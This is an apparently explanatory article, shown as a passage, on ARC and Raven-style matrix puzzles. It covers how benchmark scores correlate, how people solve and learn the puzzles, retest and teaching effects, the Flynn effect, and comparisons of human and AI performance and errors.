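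Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a topic that is well covered online will be easier for nearly all of them, and developers who improve their data will raise many scores at once. Krakauer adds that laboratories know which benchmarks people watch and optimize for them. The models are also not independent of each other. Of the 29 that Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and several were larger and smaller versions of the same system. Estimating how abilities are related from such a sample is a bit like doing so for humans using a few families, with parents and small children counted as separate people.

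### ARC scores beside other measures of AI ability

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Model rankings on different benchmarks tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, but agreement with the index is partly automatic because the benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks with results spanning many years tend to have higher correlations. For example, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would score below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test.

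A single scale describes ARC scores less well once people are included. In 2026, researchers extending the index added human test takers. People did very well on ARC-like puzzles but scored close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models did the opposite. A single ability cannot produce both patterns, so the researchers fitted a model with four abilities. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual test called VPCT were the main benchmarks for the one they named fluid intelligence.

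The name is an interpretation, because the analysis only shows that the three tests rank people and models in a similar way. Puzzles that people find easy and models find hard would be grouped separately from the science questions whether they tested reasoning, eyesight or the handling of grids. The data were also thin, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark, and the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. In most runs of the analysis, the best models fell between the average person and the experts on this ability, but in four of the ten runs they were below the average person.

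Individual models can also have very uneven results. GPT-5.6, for example, was strong at mathematics but scored low on ARC-AGI-3. It is therefore unsafe to infer a model's ARC performance from its general benchmark scores, or its other abilities from its ARC score.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a 100-point scale based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The scale gives Raven-style matrices only four points, as a measure of inductive reasoning rather than overall intelligence. An AI system gets one point for scoring above the human median or two for reaching the 90th percentile, and it is scored separately on problems shown as pictures and problems described in words.

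### Correlation and cause

Even a perfectly measured common factor need not correspond to a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many unrelated processes could produce one. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, each test draws equally on 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum. Two tests with randomly chosen processes will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. That is roughly the average correlation between human tests, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which is well established, from *g* as a cause inside the head, which remains a theory.

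Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why AI models' scores go together across benchmarks. One underlying ability may drive performance on everything (the "deep" explanation), or developers may work on each skill separately because customers want them all (the "contingent" explanation). The two predict nearly the same scores, but Epoch AI's analysis slightly favors the contingent explanation. The largest component after the general one distinguished models that were good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. If a single ability drove everything, that work should have improved their mathematics as well.

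Correlations are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If people's ARC scores were unrelated to their scores on number series, it would be hard to keep calling ARC a test of fluid reasoning. A strong correlation would support that description but would not show what causes the scores, just as children's shoe size correlates with reading ability only because both increase with age. To find the cause, researchers have to intervene, for example by teaching people the rules beforehand or changing a model's training data, and see which scores change.

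Epoch AI suggests a simpler test for models, which is to give them an unusual task they could not have trained on and check whether the general component predicts the result. ARC's private puzzles look like a good candidate, but outsiders don't know how many similar grids were in a model's training data.

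## How people solve the puzzles

Researchers have studied how people solve the puzzles by tracking their eyes, recording their clicks and asking them to explain their reasoning. These methods provide evidence of how a person reached an answer, which correlations do not. That evidence helps in interpreting scores, because a right answer is a sign of fluid reasoning only if the person worked out the rule.

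### Finding rules and keeping track of them

The most influential account of how people solve matrix problems is *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), by the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell. They tracked the eye movements of a small group of college students working on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices and had students think aloud. High and low scorers alike worked in small steps. They compared figures in pairs, found one rule, then went back to look for the next. Carpenter and her colleagues sorted the rules into five types:

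| Rule | Across a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same | three black figures |
| Pairwise progression | A feature changes by a regular step | 1 dot, 2 dots, 3 dots |
| Addition or subtraction | Two figures combine, or one is taken away from the other, to make the third | vertical line, horizontal line, cross |
| Distribution of three values | Three variants appear once each, in any order | circle, square, triangle |
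| Distribution of two values | Two figures share an element that the third lacks | star, star, no star |

*Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (Preuß and Preckel, 2025) describes a theory that people solve matrix puzzles using two mental processes, correspondence finding and goal management. Correspondence finding means comparing elements in different cells and working out the rule that connects them. Goal management means splitting the problem into parts and remembering the finished ones. In one example, half-circles turn by 90 degrees from cell to cell while dots add up along the row. The solver has to notice that the half-circles and the dots follow separate rules, then remember one rule while looking for the other.

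Carpenter and her colleagues turned the theory into two computer programs. FAIRAVEN performed about as well as the median student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN about as well as the best. The researchers wrote descriptions of the figures for both programs, so neither had to process images. BETTERAVEN could find more abstract rules than FAIRAVEN, including the distribution of two values, where the solver has to treat a missing element as part of the pattern. It also had a goal monitor, which made it work on one rule at a time and back up when an attempt failed. In the programs, these two advantages were enough to produce a gap like the one between average and top students, though other differences might produce it too.

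Later evidence supports the idea that working on one rule at a time helps. Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, gave 198 university students matrix problems without answer options. The students built each answer by clicking on symbols, and each rule had its own group of symbols. On one problem with two rules, 119 students got both right, and almost all of them finished with one rule before starting on the other. Switching back and forth was more common among the other students. Switching may result from difficulty as well as cause it, since people who can't find a rule have a reason to try something else.

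On average, the students solved 38% of the problems but got 63% of the rules in them right. The problem score is lower because one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong. Someone with a low score may therefore be finding most of the rules.

The theory also predicts that a person's chance of solving a problem is the product of their chances of handling each rule, but this prediction has less support. For example, someone with an 80% chance of handling one rule and a 50% chance of handling another should have a 40% chance of solving a problem that needs both. Preuß and Preckel tested this idea on data from 633 people recruited from schools and clubs for the gifted. Multiplying the chances explained 49% of the differences in difficulty between problems, while a model in which each feature of a problem adds a fixed amount to its difficulty explained 83%. But the participants had studied all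 the rules beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about problems whose rules people have to discover.

### Building the answer or eliminating options

People can use the options printed below a matrix in two ways. In constructive matching, they work out the missing figure and then look for it among the options. In response elimination, they go through the options and reject the ones that look wrong.

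A solver can eliminate the wrong options without finding a rule or even looking at the grid. Suppose the options for the earlier problem with shapes and dots are a square with three dots, a square with two dots, a circle with three dots and a triangle with one dot. The most common shape is a square and the most common number of dots is three. Only the first option has both, and it is the right answer.

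The trick works because test writers often make wrong options by changing parts of the right one. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) cites research showing that the trick identifies the answer to about half of the problems in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, and to between 35% and 75% of those in four other tests. Pallentin's team designed their own test, the HeiQ, so that the trick wouldn't work. In the example, replacing the triangle with a two-dot circle would stop it from working, because each shape and each number of dots would then appear twice. HeiQ scores were more closely related to school grades than Raven scores were, although the tests also differ in other ways.

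Scores measure reasoning less well when people eliminate answer options, because the scores then depend partly on the method each person chose. Pallentin and colleagues describe evidence that people with lower working memory capacity who construct their answers can outscore people with higher capacity who eliminate options.

Eye tracking shows how common each method is among weaker and stronger solvers. Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, recorded the eye movements of 300 people on a matrix test. Those with higher reasoning scores spent a larger share of their time on the grid, waited longer before looking at the options and switched between the two less often. According to *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, children rely more on building the answer as they get older, and elimination was linked to poor performance in both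 children and adults. Poor reasoning may also lead to elimination, because a person who cannot find the rule has few other ways to choose an answer. Many people mix the methods, for example by finding one rule, rejecting the options that break it, and repeating until one option is left.

### Edits and written rules on ARC puzzles

Static ARC puzzles have no answer options to eliminate. People draw their answers, which leaves a detailed record of their steps. In *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues gave 95 people ten puzzles each from a set of 40. In one puzzle, a red and a yellow object had to line up with a blue one. People took many routes to the answer but tended to pass through the same few intermediate grids, in which one whole object was in place and another was still missing or out of line. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that people plan in terms of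 objects rather than individual cells, which fits the core knowledge priors that Chollet built into ARC.

Most of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the rule. In the larger of the two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, people waited longer before their first edit on harder puzzles (a correlation of 0.69). The number of unnecessary edits was unrelated to difficulty. People made similar edits on easy puzzles, but their edits varied more as the puzzles got harder.

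Johnson and colleagues asked people to solve ARC puzzles and write down the rule for each one. People used much the same words for the same puzzle, and puzzles that needed longer descriptions tended to be harder. Some people used everyday ideas, such as calling a cell that stuck out from a box its "tail". Johnson and colleagues suggest that such knowledge, beyond the core priors, helps people solve the puzzles quickly. If they are right, an ARC score reflects some crystallized ability as well as fluid reasoning.

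A written rule is better evidence of understanding if someone else can use it. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) turned ARC into a two-player game. A describer saw the examples and wrote instructions, and a builder who had not seen the examples tried to draw the answer from the instructions. For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description led a builder to the right grid. Like solvability, this figure counts a puzzle after a single success. Builders succeeded in only about half of their attempts, and describers could read earlier descriptions that had passed a check.

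The successful descriptions did more than list steps. For the sliding-cells puzzle, a describer might write:

- "There is a grey line along one edge and a few coloured cells." (framing)
- "Move each coloured cell straight toward the line until it touches." (procedure)
- "You should end up with as many coloured cells as you started with." (validation)

Acquaviva and colleagues found that these three kinds of phrase were about equally common. Describers apparently expected a procedure alone to be ambiguous and relied on the builder to recognize which ideas were relevant.

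### What mistakes reveal

Many wrong answers come from people who nearly found the rule, or who found it but made a mistake applying it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which used ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, lists careless errors such as a grid one row too large, near misses by people who had clearly grasped the idea, and blank or copied grids from people who gave up. Only some of these errors are failures of reasoning, so a human score also depends on care and motivation.

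Different people also make the same mistakes. On one pattern-completion puzzle in Ahn and colleagues' study, 54 people drew the correct answer on their first attempt, but three wrong answers were more common between them. This suggests that the examples led many people to the same unintended rule. Such an answer scores no better than a random grid, although the person may have reasoned sensibly from limited evidence.

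AI systems, at least older ones, have made different errors from people. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of 1,729 people with those of two systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the grid size was right, human and machine errors both differed from the correct grid in about 19% of cells. They differed from each other in about 25%, so people and machines were getting different cells wrong. People chose the wrong grid size more often than the systems did, and about a tenth of people's errors were copies of a grid they had been shown.

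LeGris and colleagues also argued that people are better than the two AI systems at correcting themselves. A second attempt raised the number of puzzles people solved by 21% to 26%, compared with 7% to 9% for the systems. The comparison is not quite fair, because people learned that their first answer was wrong before trying again. The GPT-4o system got no such feedback and picked its guesses by a vote among thousands of candidate programs.

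Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, included children in the comparison. They tested visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, and several dozen language models, on simplified puzzles with only one example pair. They sorted the mistakes into three main types:

- **Copy errors** repeat one of the grids shown, in whole or in large part. They were common in children under nine and in language models.
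- **Concept errors** apply the right idea with a slip, such as moving a cell too far. People made them much more often than models did.
- **Matrix errors** combine the grids cell by cell, for example by putting every coloured cell from all three grids into one. On the harder puzzles, they were more common in models.

Two puzzles happened to have two valid answers, one based on inside and outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. People who solved them used the inside-outside idea in 115 of 141 cases, while models did so in one of seven. Seven cases is a very small sample, and the models received the grids as digits, which may encourage arithmetic. GPT-4 with vision also made many matrix errors when given both the picture and the digits. All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so their mistakes are not evidence about current systems.

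### Thinking aloud in the games

Clicks are harder to interpret in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who pushes the same block five times may be testing an idea, following a plan or repeating a mistake. Liu, Warrier and colleagues therefore recorded people talking while they played (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026).

Paid participants first had ten minutes to finish a practice game, and those who failed could not continue. The rest received three games, with up to an hour for each. Participants were told to explain their thinking in detail rather than finish quickly, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The collection has 144 runs by 64 people across the 25 public games, totaling 136,876 actions. It contains only runs in which the player completed the game.

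Liu and colleagues compared these with published AI runs on the same games, mainly 119 successful runs by models with a harness. A harness is software that gives a model its observations, stores its memory and passes its actions to the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned most of the labels for both groups, and the researchers checked samples. They agreed with 97 of the 100 labels they checked for when a player had understood a game mechanism, and with all 30 they checked for the purpose of an action. Because that second sample was small, the error rate for purpose labels could still be as high as about 10%.

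| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a qualitative description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Runs with an analogy from outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| *Actions taken to gather information:* | | |
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |
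| *Errors later corrected:* | | |
| Wrong beliefs about a mechanism | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Failed plans | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Slips in carrying out an action | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

A qualitative description gives the general idea of a mechanism and leaves out details. One player said an enemy was following their path and planned to lure it away, without working out how many moves it lagged behind. An AI system playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers and its round trip as eight moves. The difference may be partly due to how the descriptions were recorded. People spoke as they played, while the AI systems left written notes and code. Some of the AI systems' harnesses also built working programs of the game, which require exact numbers.

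The gap in exploration is also less certain than it looks. In one run, a player clicked on some new, unfamiliar purple objects to see what would happen, which counts as open-ended exploration because the player had no hypothesis. Of the AI systems' information-seeking, 35.5% was labeled mixed. If most of those cases included some open-ended exploration, the AI total could be as high as 46%, slightly above the human figure.

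People and AI systems corrected similar shares of their wrong beliefs and failed plans. One player, for example, thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking on its white end was enough. The human rates are probably too high for people in general, because players who never recovered from an error were less likely to finish and enter the data. The AI systems had about five recorded wrong beliefs per run, compared with one in every ten human runs. Liu and colleagues point out that written notes and code make such beliefs easier to spot, while a player may never mention one.

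People also needed more actions than AI systems with a harness. On average, they showed that they understood a mechanism 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the AI systems. Once they had understood all the main mechanisms, they took another 95 actions to finish the level, compared with 49. The second comparison covers only 228 of the 1,057 levels people completed, because the recordings of the others did not show that the player had understood all the main mechanisms. People were told to put explanation before speed, which may also have affected how they played.

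### Similar processes or similar results

On one view, human scores are a valid yardstick for AI only if people and AI systems solve the puzzles by similar processes. Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity, a score measures fluid reasoning only if fluid reasoning produces it. Even among people, two test-takers can get the same Raven score when only one of them can find the rules, because the other can eliminate wrong answer options. Removing the options would expose the difference. An AI system with the same score may likewise have used a shortcut.

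The other answer is that similar results are enough. People also differ in how they solve puzzles. They mix strategies on matrices and make different edits on hard ARC puzzles, yet psychologists still compare their scores. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, which doesn't require the system to work like a human mind. Someone who only wants to know whether a system can solve new puzzles just needs to see it solve enough of them.

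To support a claim that a solver reasons, it seems enough to show that its method depends on a rule that holds beyond the examples, which is a weaker requirement than human-like thinking. Researchers can check this by varying the puzzles, as Mitchell recommends, without knowing how the solver works. A player who says that an enemy "follows me" and a program that stores the enemy's exact route could both pass. A solver that combines the example grids cell by cell would usually fail, even if it happened to get one answer right.

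## What practice and teaching do to people's scores

If people's scores rise a lot after a few minutes of practice or teaching, the puzzles probably measure knowledge as well as reasoning, because fluid reasoning is unlikely to improve that fast. Psychologists have tested the effects of practice and teaching many times, mostly with matrix problems and other conventional ability tests.

### Taking the test again

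People usually score higher the second time they take an ability test. Researchers express this retest effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare tests with different scales. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about four IQ points, which would move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 60th percentile. The gain was 0.24 without coaching and 0.70 with it. It was also larger when people got the same questions again than when they got different questions of the same kind and difficulty.

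Most of the improvement from retaking a test comes early. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies in which people took a test up to four times, and found that scores stopped rising after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) cites estimates that the gains take between two and thirteen years to disappear.

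In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs. The candidates' scores rose from the first test to the second and again from the second to the third. Some gains in real selection tests would occur without any learning, because people who retake a test have often done badly the first time, partly through bad luck, and average luck on the next attempt is enough to raise their scores.

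In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) found that scores rose much faster with practice. Their 203 participants improved by about 10 IQ points from each session to the next. The gains showed no sign of shrinking by the third session, but that was the last one, so the study cannot show when they would stop. The test covered memory, speed and creativity as well as reasoning, and memory improved most, so only part of the 10-point gain comes from reasoning.

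Practice also raises scores on Raven's matrices. In a 2003 study, the psychologists Douglas Bors and François Vigneau gave the same people the Advanced Progressive Matrices three times, and average scores rose across the sessions.

A person who scores higher on a retest may have become better at reasoning. They may also have been less nervous or more used to how the test works, which would make the second score a better measure of their reasoning than the first. But if they remembered questions or learned tricks, the second score is a worse measure.

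Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad found evidence in 2007 that second scores can be worse measures than first scores. The retest scores they analysed depended less on *g* and more on memory, and no longer predicted performance outside the test. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) describes a milder problem. Candidates gained half a standard deviation when they retook a cognitive ability test. Among people with the same test score, those who had passed on the first attempt later did better academically than those who had needed a second. For a knowledge test, however, the second score was the better predictor, perhaps because candidates had studied in the meantime.

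### Teaching the rules

Most matrix tests reuse a small set of rules, so a teacher can explain nearly all of them in one short lesson. Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video increases test scores*, randomly assigned students to watch either a video of less than 14 minutes about the rules or an unrelated video of similar length. The first experiment had 112 psychology students, and the second had 229 trainee teachers. In both, the students who learned the rules scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher on the matrix test that followed, which means their average student did better than about 88% of those who watched the unrelated video.

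That is several times the usual retest effect. It would equal about 18 IQ points if students' scores varied as much as the general population's, but they probably vary less, so the true equivalent is likely smaller.

In *You Can Play the Game Without Knowing the Rules*, Levacher, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave 882 people problems with no answer options, so participants had to build each answer. Those who had received information about the rules solved 61% of the problems on average, compared with 41% for those who had not.

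*Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, by Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), looked at which rules are worth teaching. The test used two easy rules and two difficult ones:

| Rule | What appears in the third figure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | everything in the first two figures | easy |
| Subtraction | the first figure without the parts shown in the second | easy |
| Intersection | only what the first two figures have in common | difficult |
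| Single-element addition | only what appears in exactly one of the first two figures | difficult |

The researchers randomly assigned 287 people to learn none of the four rules, only the easy ones, only the difficult ones or all four. The median person who learned only the difficult rules got 95% of the rules in the test right. The median was 92% for people who learned all four and 88% for each of the other two groups. Learning only the difficult rules also helped people with the easy ones, perhaps because it left them more time and attention for the rest of the problem.

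The untaught group scored so well that it had little room to improve, which may explain why the easy rules seemed not worth teaching. The advantage of learning two rules over learning all four could also be due to chance, since it was one of six comparisons and only moderately significant (*p* = 0.02). The evidence that learning the difficult rules is better than learning none is much stronger.

Teaching raised scores, but they were still useful for comparing people. Schneider and colleagues gave all their students a separate intelligence test before the videos. Its correlation with the matrix scores was about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. The correlation did not differ significantly in either experiment between students who had learned the rules and those who had not, but the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have been missed. With 56 people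 in a group, for example, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lievens and colleagues, who found that retest scores depended less on *g* than first scores did. One possible reason is that everyone in a taught group gets the same lesson, whereas what people learn from an earlier test depends on how much they remember.

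Levacher and colleagues also checked whether teaching changed how the individual problems worked and, like Krautter and colleagues, found no sign that it did. By the usual statistical standard, the test had measurement invariance between people who knew the rules and people who didn't. Taken literally, this would mean the taught group had more of the ability being measured. But a few minutes of explanation are unlikely to have improved anyone's fluid reasoning by that much, so the ability in the statistical model must include knowledge of matrix rules.

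The check could not have distinguished the effect of a lesson from a rise in ability. It flags only problems that are unusually easy for one group compared with the other problems, so it would not detect a lesson that made every problem easier to a similar degree. An AI system that had learned matrix rules in training could pass the same check, even if it reasoned no better than before.

### How much of a gain is strategy

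The cause of a rise in people's scores can be different from the cause of the differences between them. Suppose a group of adults measure their height barefoot and then in shoes. The whole increase comes from the shoes, but their differences in height still come almost entirely from their bodies. Similarly, people's first Raven scores could differ mainly because some people reason better, while their later gains come mainly from using a better method.

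In *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) looked for a change in how people solve the puzzles. They recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices in two sessions. The order in which people look at the cells and answer options is evidence of whether they are building the answer or eliminating options.

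Changes in these eye-movement patterns accounted for a third of the variance in score gains, which means a third of the differences in how much people improved, not a third of the average improvement. Once Hayes and colleagues allowed for strategy, the remaining gains were not statistically significant. With only 35 people, that is weak evidence that no other gain existed. Eye tracking also cannot detect a change of strategy that does not affect where a person looks, so strategy's true share of the variance could be higher than a third.

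### Gains on tests with high and low *g* loadings

If practice improved general ability (*g*), it should help most on the tests that depend most on *g*. Suppose four tests have *g* loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and practice raises people's *g* by the equivalent of 5 IQ points. Scores should then rise by 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 points. If people learned only tricks for particular tests, there would be no reason to expect that order. The gains might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, with the smallest on the test that depends most on *g*.

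In a 2007 meta-analysis of 64 retest studies, Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier found that people gained less from retaking tests with higher *g* loadings. After statistical corrections, the correlation between *g* loading and gain was −1.00, the lowest possible value. They concluded that the gains had nothing to do with *g*.

The correlation does not quite prove this, because larger gains in specific skills can mask a small improvement in *g*. In the example, a rise of one IQ point in *g* could account for 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 points of the respective gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The pattern does show that most of the improvement came from something other than *g*.

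Raven's matrices do not fit the pattern well. They have a high *g* loading, yet *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ* (Armstrong and Woodley, 2014) describes them as particularly sensitive to practice. Armstrong and Woodley suggest that Raven's depends heavily on *g* at first, when people have to discover the rules, and then more on remembering and reusing those rules. This fits Lievens and colleagues' finding that retest scores are more weakly related to *g*.

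But getting used to the rules does not always weaken the connection between scores and general ability. In the mixed-problem experiment Chuderski described, *g* loadings were higher when people could get used to each test's rules. Learning a rule quickly and reusing it may itself be part of general ability. If so, practice within one sitting is less of a problem than some people knowing the rules beforehand.

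### Training working memory

Working memory is closely related to fluid reasoning, so training it might also improve reasoning. In 2008, the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that it did. Their participants practised dual n-back, a task in which a square appears in different places on a screen while a voice reads out letters. At the two-back level, they respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from two steps earlier. The task gets harder as they improve. Participants who had trained did better on matrix tests afterward than people who had not, and those who trained for more days gained more.

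This result attracted attention because remembering positions and letters looks nothing like completing a matrix. Nobody had taught the participants matrix rules, so the usual explanation for a gain, that people had learned the rules, did not seem to apply. But the comparison group had done no training, and people who have put weeks of effort into training may try harder on the final test.

In 2013, Thomas Redick and his colleagues compared dual n-back training with other conditions, including a group that trained on a visual search task instead. People got better at the task they practised, but after 20 sessions the dual n-back group had gained no more on tests of fluid intelligence than the other groups. Most later research has also found that working-memory training improves performance on similar memory tasks but has little or no effect on reasoning and other skills unlike those practised.

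Even a gain over a control group may not reflect a gain in ability. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can unknowingly pick up procedures during training and use them on the final test. The effect of training on working memory itself is also easy to overestimate. In Scharfen, Jansen and Holling's meta-analysis of working-memory tests, people gained 0.28 standard deviations just from taking a test a second time, and their scores kept rising until the fourth. A training programme that did nothing would therefore seem to work if its designers compared scores before and after without a control group.

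If weeks of training hardly affect fluid reasoning, the large gains from a 14-minute video about matrix rules are probably gains in knowledge.

### The rise in Raven scores across generations

The same question arises on a much larger scale with the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. Armstrong and Woodley give the average rise as about three IQ points per decade, but on Raven's matrices it was five to seven. They collected figures for 14 tests and rated how far each relies on a small set of rules, from 1 (hardly at all) to 4 (almost entirely). Here are seven of the tests:

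| Test | Rise per decade (IQ points) | Reliance on a few rules |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices | 5.7 | 4 |
| Jenkins Non-Verbal Test | 4.9 | 3 |
| Similarities (saying what two things have in common) | 4.0 | 2 |
| Coding (matching symbols to a key) | 3.2 | 1 |
| Verbal tests | 2.0 | 1 |
| Cattell Culture Fair Test | 1.3 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 2 |

At 5.7 points per decade, average Raven scores would rise by about 28 points in 50 years. A person who was average at the start would have an IQ of about 72 by the later norms, lower than about 97% of the later population. Half of the earlier generation probably didn't reason that badly, so either the score does not measure reasoning alone or its meaning changed over time.

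Some evidence points to a real improvement. Armstrong and Woodley cite research finding that players of chess, bridge and Go reached a high level at younger ages, and that teachers judged their pupils to have become more intelligent in practical ways. Economic output per person also rose with test scores. But these trends could have many other causes, such as better chess books and more capital, and they are weak evidence of how well people reason about unfamiliar problems.

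Scores on Raven's rose more than four times as fast as scores on the Cattell Culture Fair Test, another set of puzzles with abstract figures. This difference is harder to explain as a general improvement in fluid reasoning, which should have raised both scores a lot. Part of the gap could arise because the data come from different countries and periods.

In *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013) applied the method of the 2007 retest study to score differences between generations, using data from 16,663 people. The correlation between a test's *g* loading and its score gain over time was −0.38, so scores tended to rise less on tests that depend more on *g*. This correlation is much weaker than the one for retesting, which makes it more compatible with some rise in *g*.

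In 2013, Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum proposed an explanation for the rise in scores across generations, based on the individual Raven problems. They found that the problems did not work the same way for different generations, which is a failure of measurement invariance. They argued that later generations were better at representing the figures abstractly and so could see analogies between them. In the matrix with shapes and dots, for example, a person has to treat a circle and a square as two values of the same feature rather than as particular shapes.

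Flynn had described a similar change as putting on "scientific spectacles". He suggested that a person in 1900, if asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Someone with a modern education says that both are mammals. The older answer is sensible, but the abstract one scores higher on the test.

Armstrong and Woodley put more weight on the rules themselves. Schools teach general procedures that pupils apply to many exercises, and popular puzzle books contain patterns like Raven's, so whole populations may have had something similar to practice on the test. Across the 14 tests, those that relied more on a few rules tended to show larger rises in scores, with a correlation of 0.60. The evidence is thin, because the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 and the two researchers did the ratings themselves. They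 acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and recommend using several raters.

The teaching experiments make it plausible that learning rules caused the twentieth-century rise in Raven scores. Scores rose by about 17 points over three decades, roughly as much as students gained from a short video, though the students' gain is probably smaller on a general-population scale. But the experiments can't show that learning rules actually caused the rise.

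The two sides of this dispute are also closer than they appear. A habit of looking for abstract categories comes from education, which makes it crystallized ability in Cattell's terms. But it also helps people solve problems they have never seen before, so someone who acquires it has arguably become a better reasoner in some sense. The rise in scores does rule out treating a Raven score as a fixed measure of reasoning that is independent of when and where a person grew up.

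### What scores from a first attempt still predict

Practice and education affect Raven-type scores, but the scores still correlate with how well people do elsewhere. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, by Weber, Jelen and colleagues (2026), reports that scores on tests in which people build their answers correlate at 0.13 to 0.32 with school grades or level of education. These correlations account for 2 to 10% of the variance, a modest share but more than knowing a few puzzle rules would probably produce. The main German admission test for psychology students includes 20 matrix problems, about 16% of the total, even though applicants have a strong incentive to prepare.

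For such tests, Levacher and colleagues recommend giving all applicants material about the rules, so that they differ less in what they know and their scores depend more on how well they use it. Researchers could do the same when they collect a human baseline for AI. An AI system that solved 50% of the problems in Levacher and colleagues' study would have scored above the average for people who had not been taught the rules (41%) and below the average for those who had (61%). The taught group is the fairer comparison for a language model that has seen many matrix problems and explanations of them.

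ARC puzzles are harder to coach this way because almost every puzzle has a new rule, and no short video could cover them all. Practice could still teach a person to look for symmetry, count objects and check an idea against every example before drawing an answer. Developers can give AI systems far more practice by training them on large numbers of similar puzzles. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, learning is part of the test, so a player's results on later levels depend on what they learned from earlier ones.

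## Human accuracy and speed on the static ARC puzzles

Researchers have measured average human accuracy on the static ARC puzzles at about 60% to 90%, depending on which puzzles people received, who they were, how they were paid and how many attempts they had.

| Puzzles | People | Puzzles per person | Pay | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 40 training puzzles | 95 online workers | 10 | $7.50, plus a possible $1 | 83.8% |
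| ARC-AGI-1, all 400 training puzzles | 783 online workers | 5 (10 for early participants) | $10, plus a possible $1 | 76.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, all 400 public evaluation puzzles | 946 online workers | 5 | $10, plus a possible $1 | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 75 training puzzles | 40 people from a university job board | 75 | $30 | 89.5% |
| The same 75 puzzles | 220 online workers | up to 75 | $5, plus 10 to 20 cents per puzzle solved | 80.1% |
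| ARC-AGI-2 candidates | 407 people in San Diego | as many as they could try in 90 minutes | $115 to $150, plus $5 per puzzle solved | 62% of attempts |

The training puzzles teach the format and are fairly easy, while the evaluation puzzles are harder. Everyone in these studies had three attempts at each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

### Average accuracy on ARC-AGI-1

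In the first of these studies, Johnson and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Participants had to solve a practice puzzle and answer questions about the instructions before starting. They took about 41 minutes in all. The most common score was ten out of ten, and even the hardest puzzle had a success rate of 38.1%.

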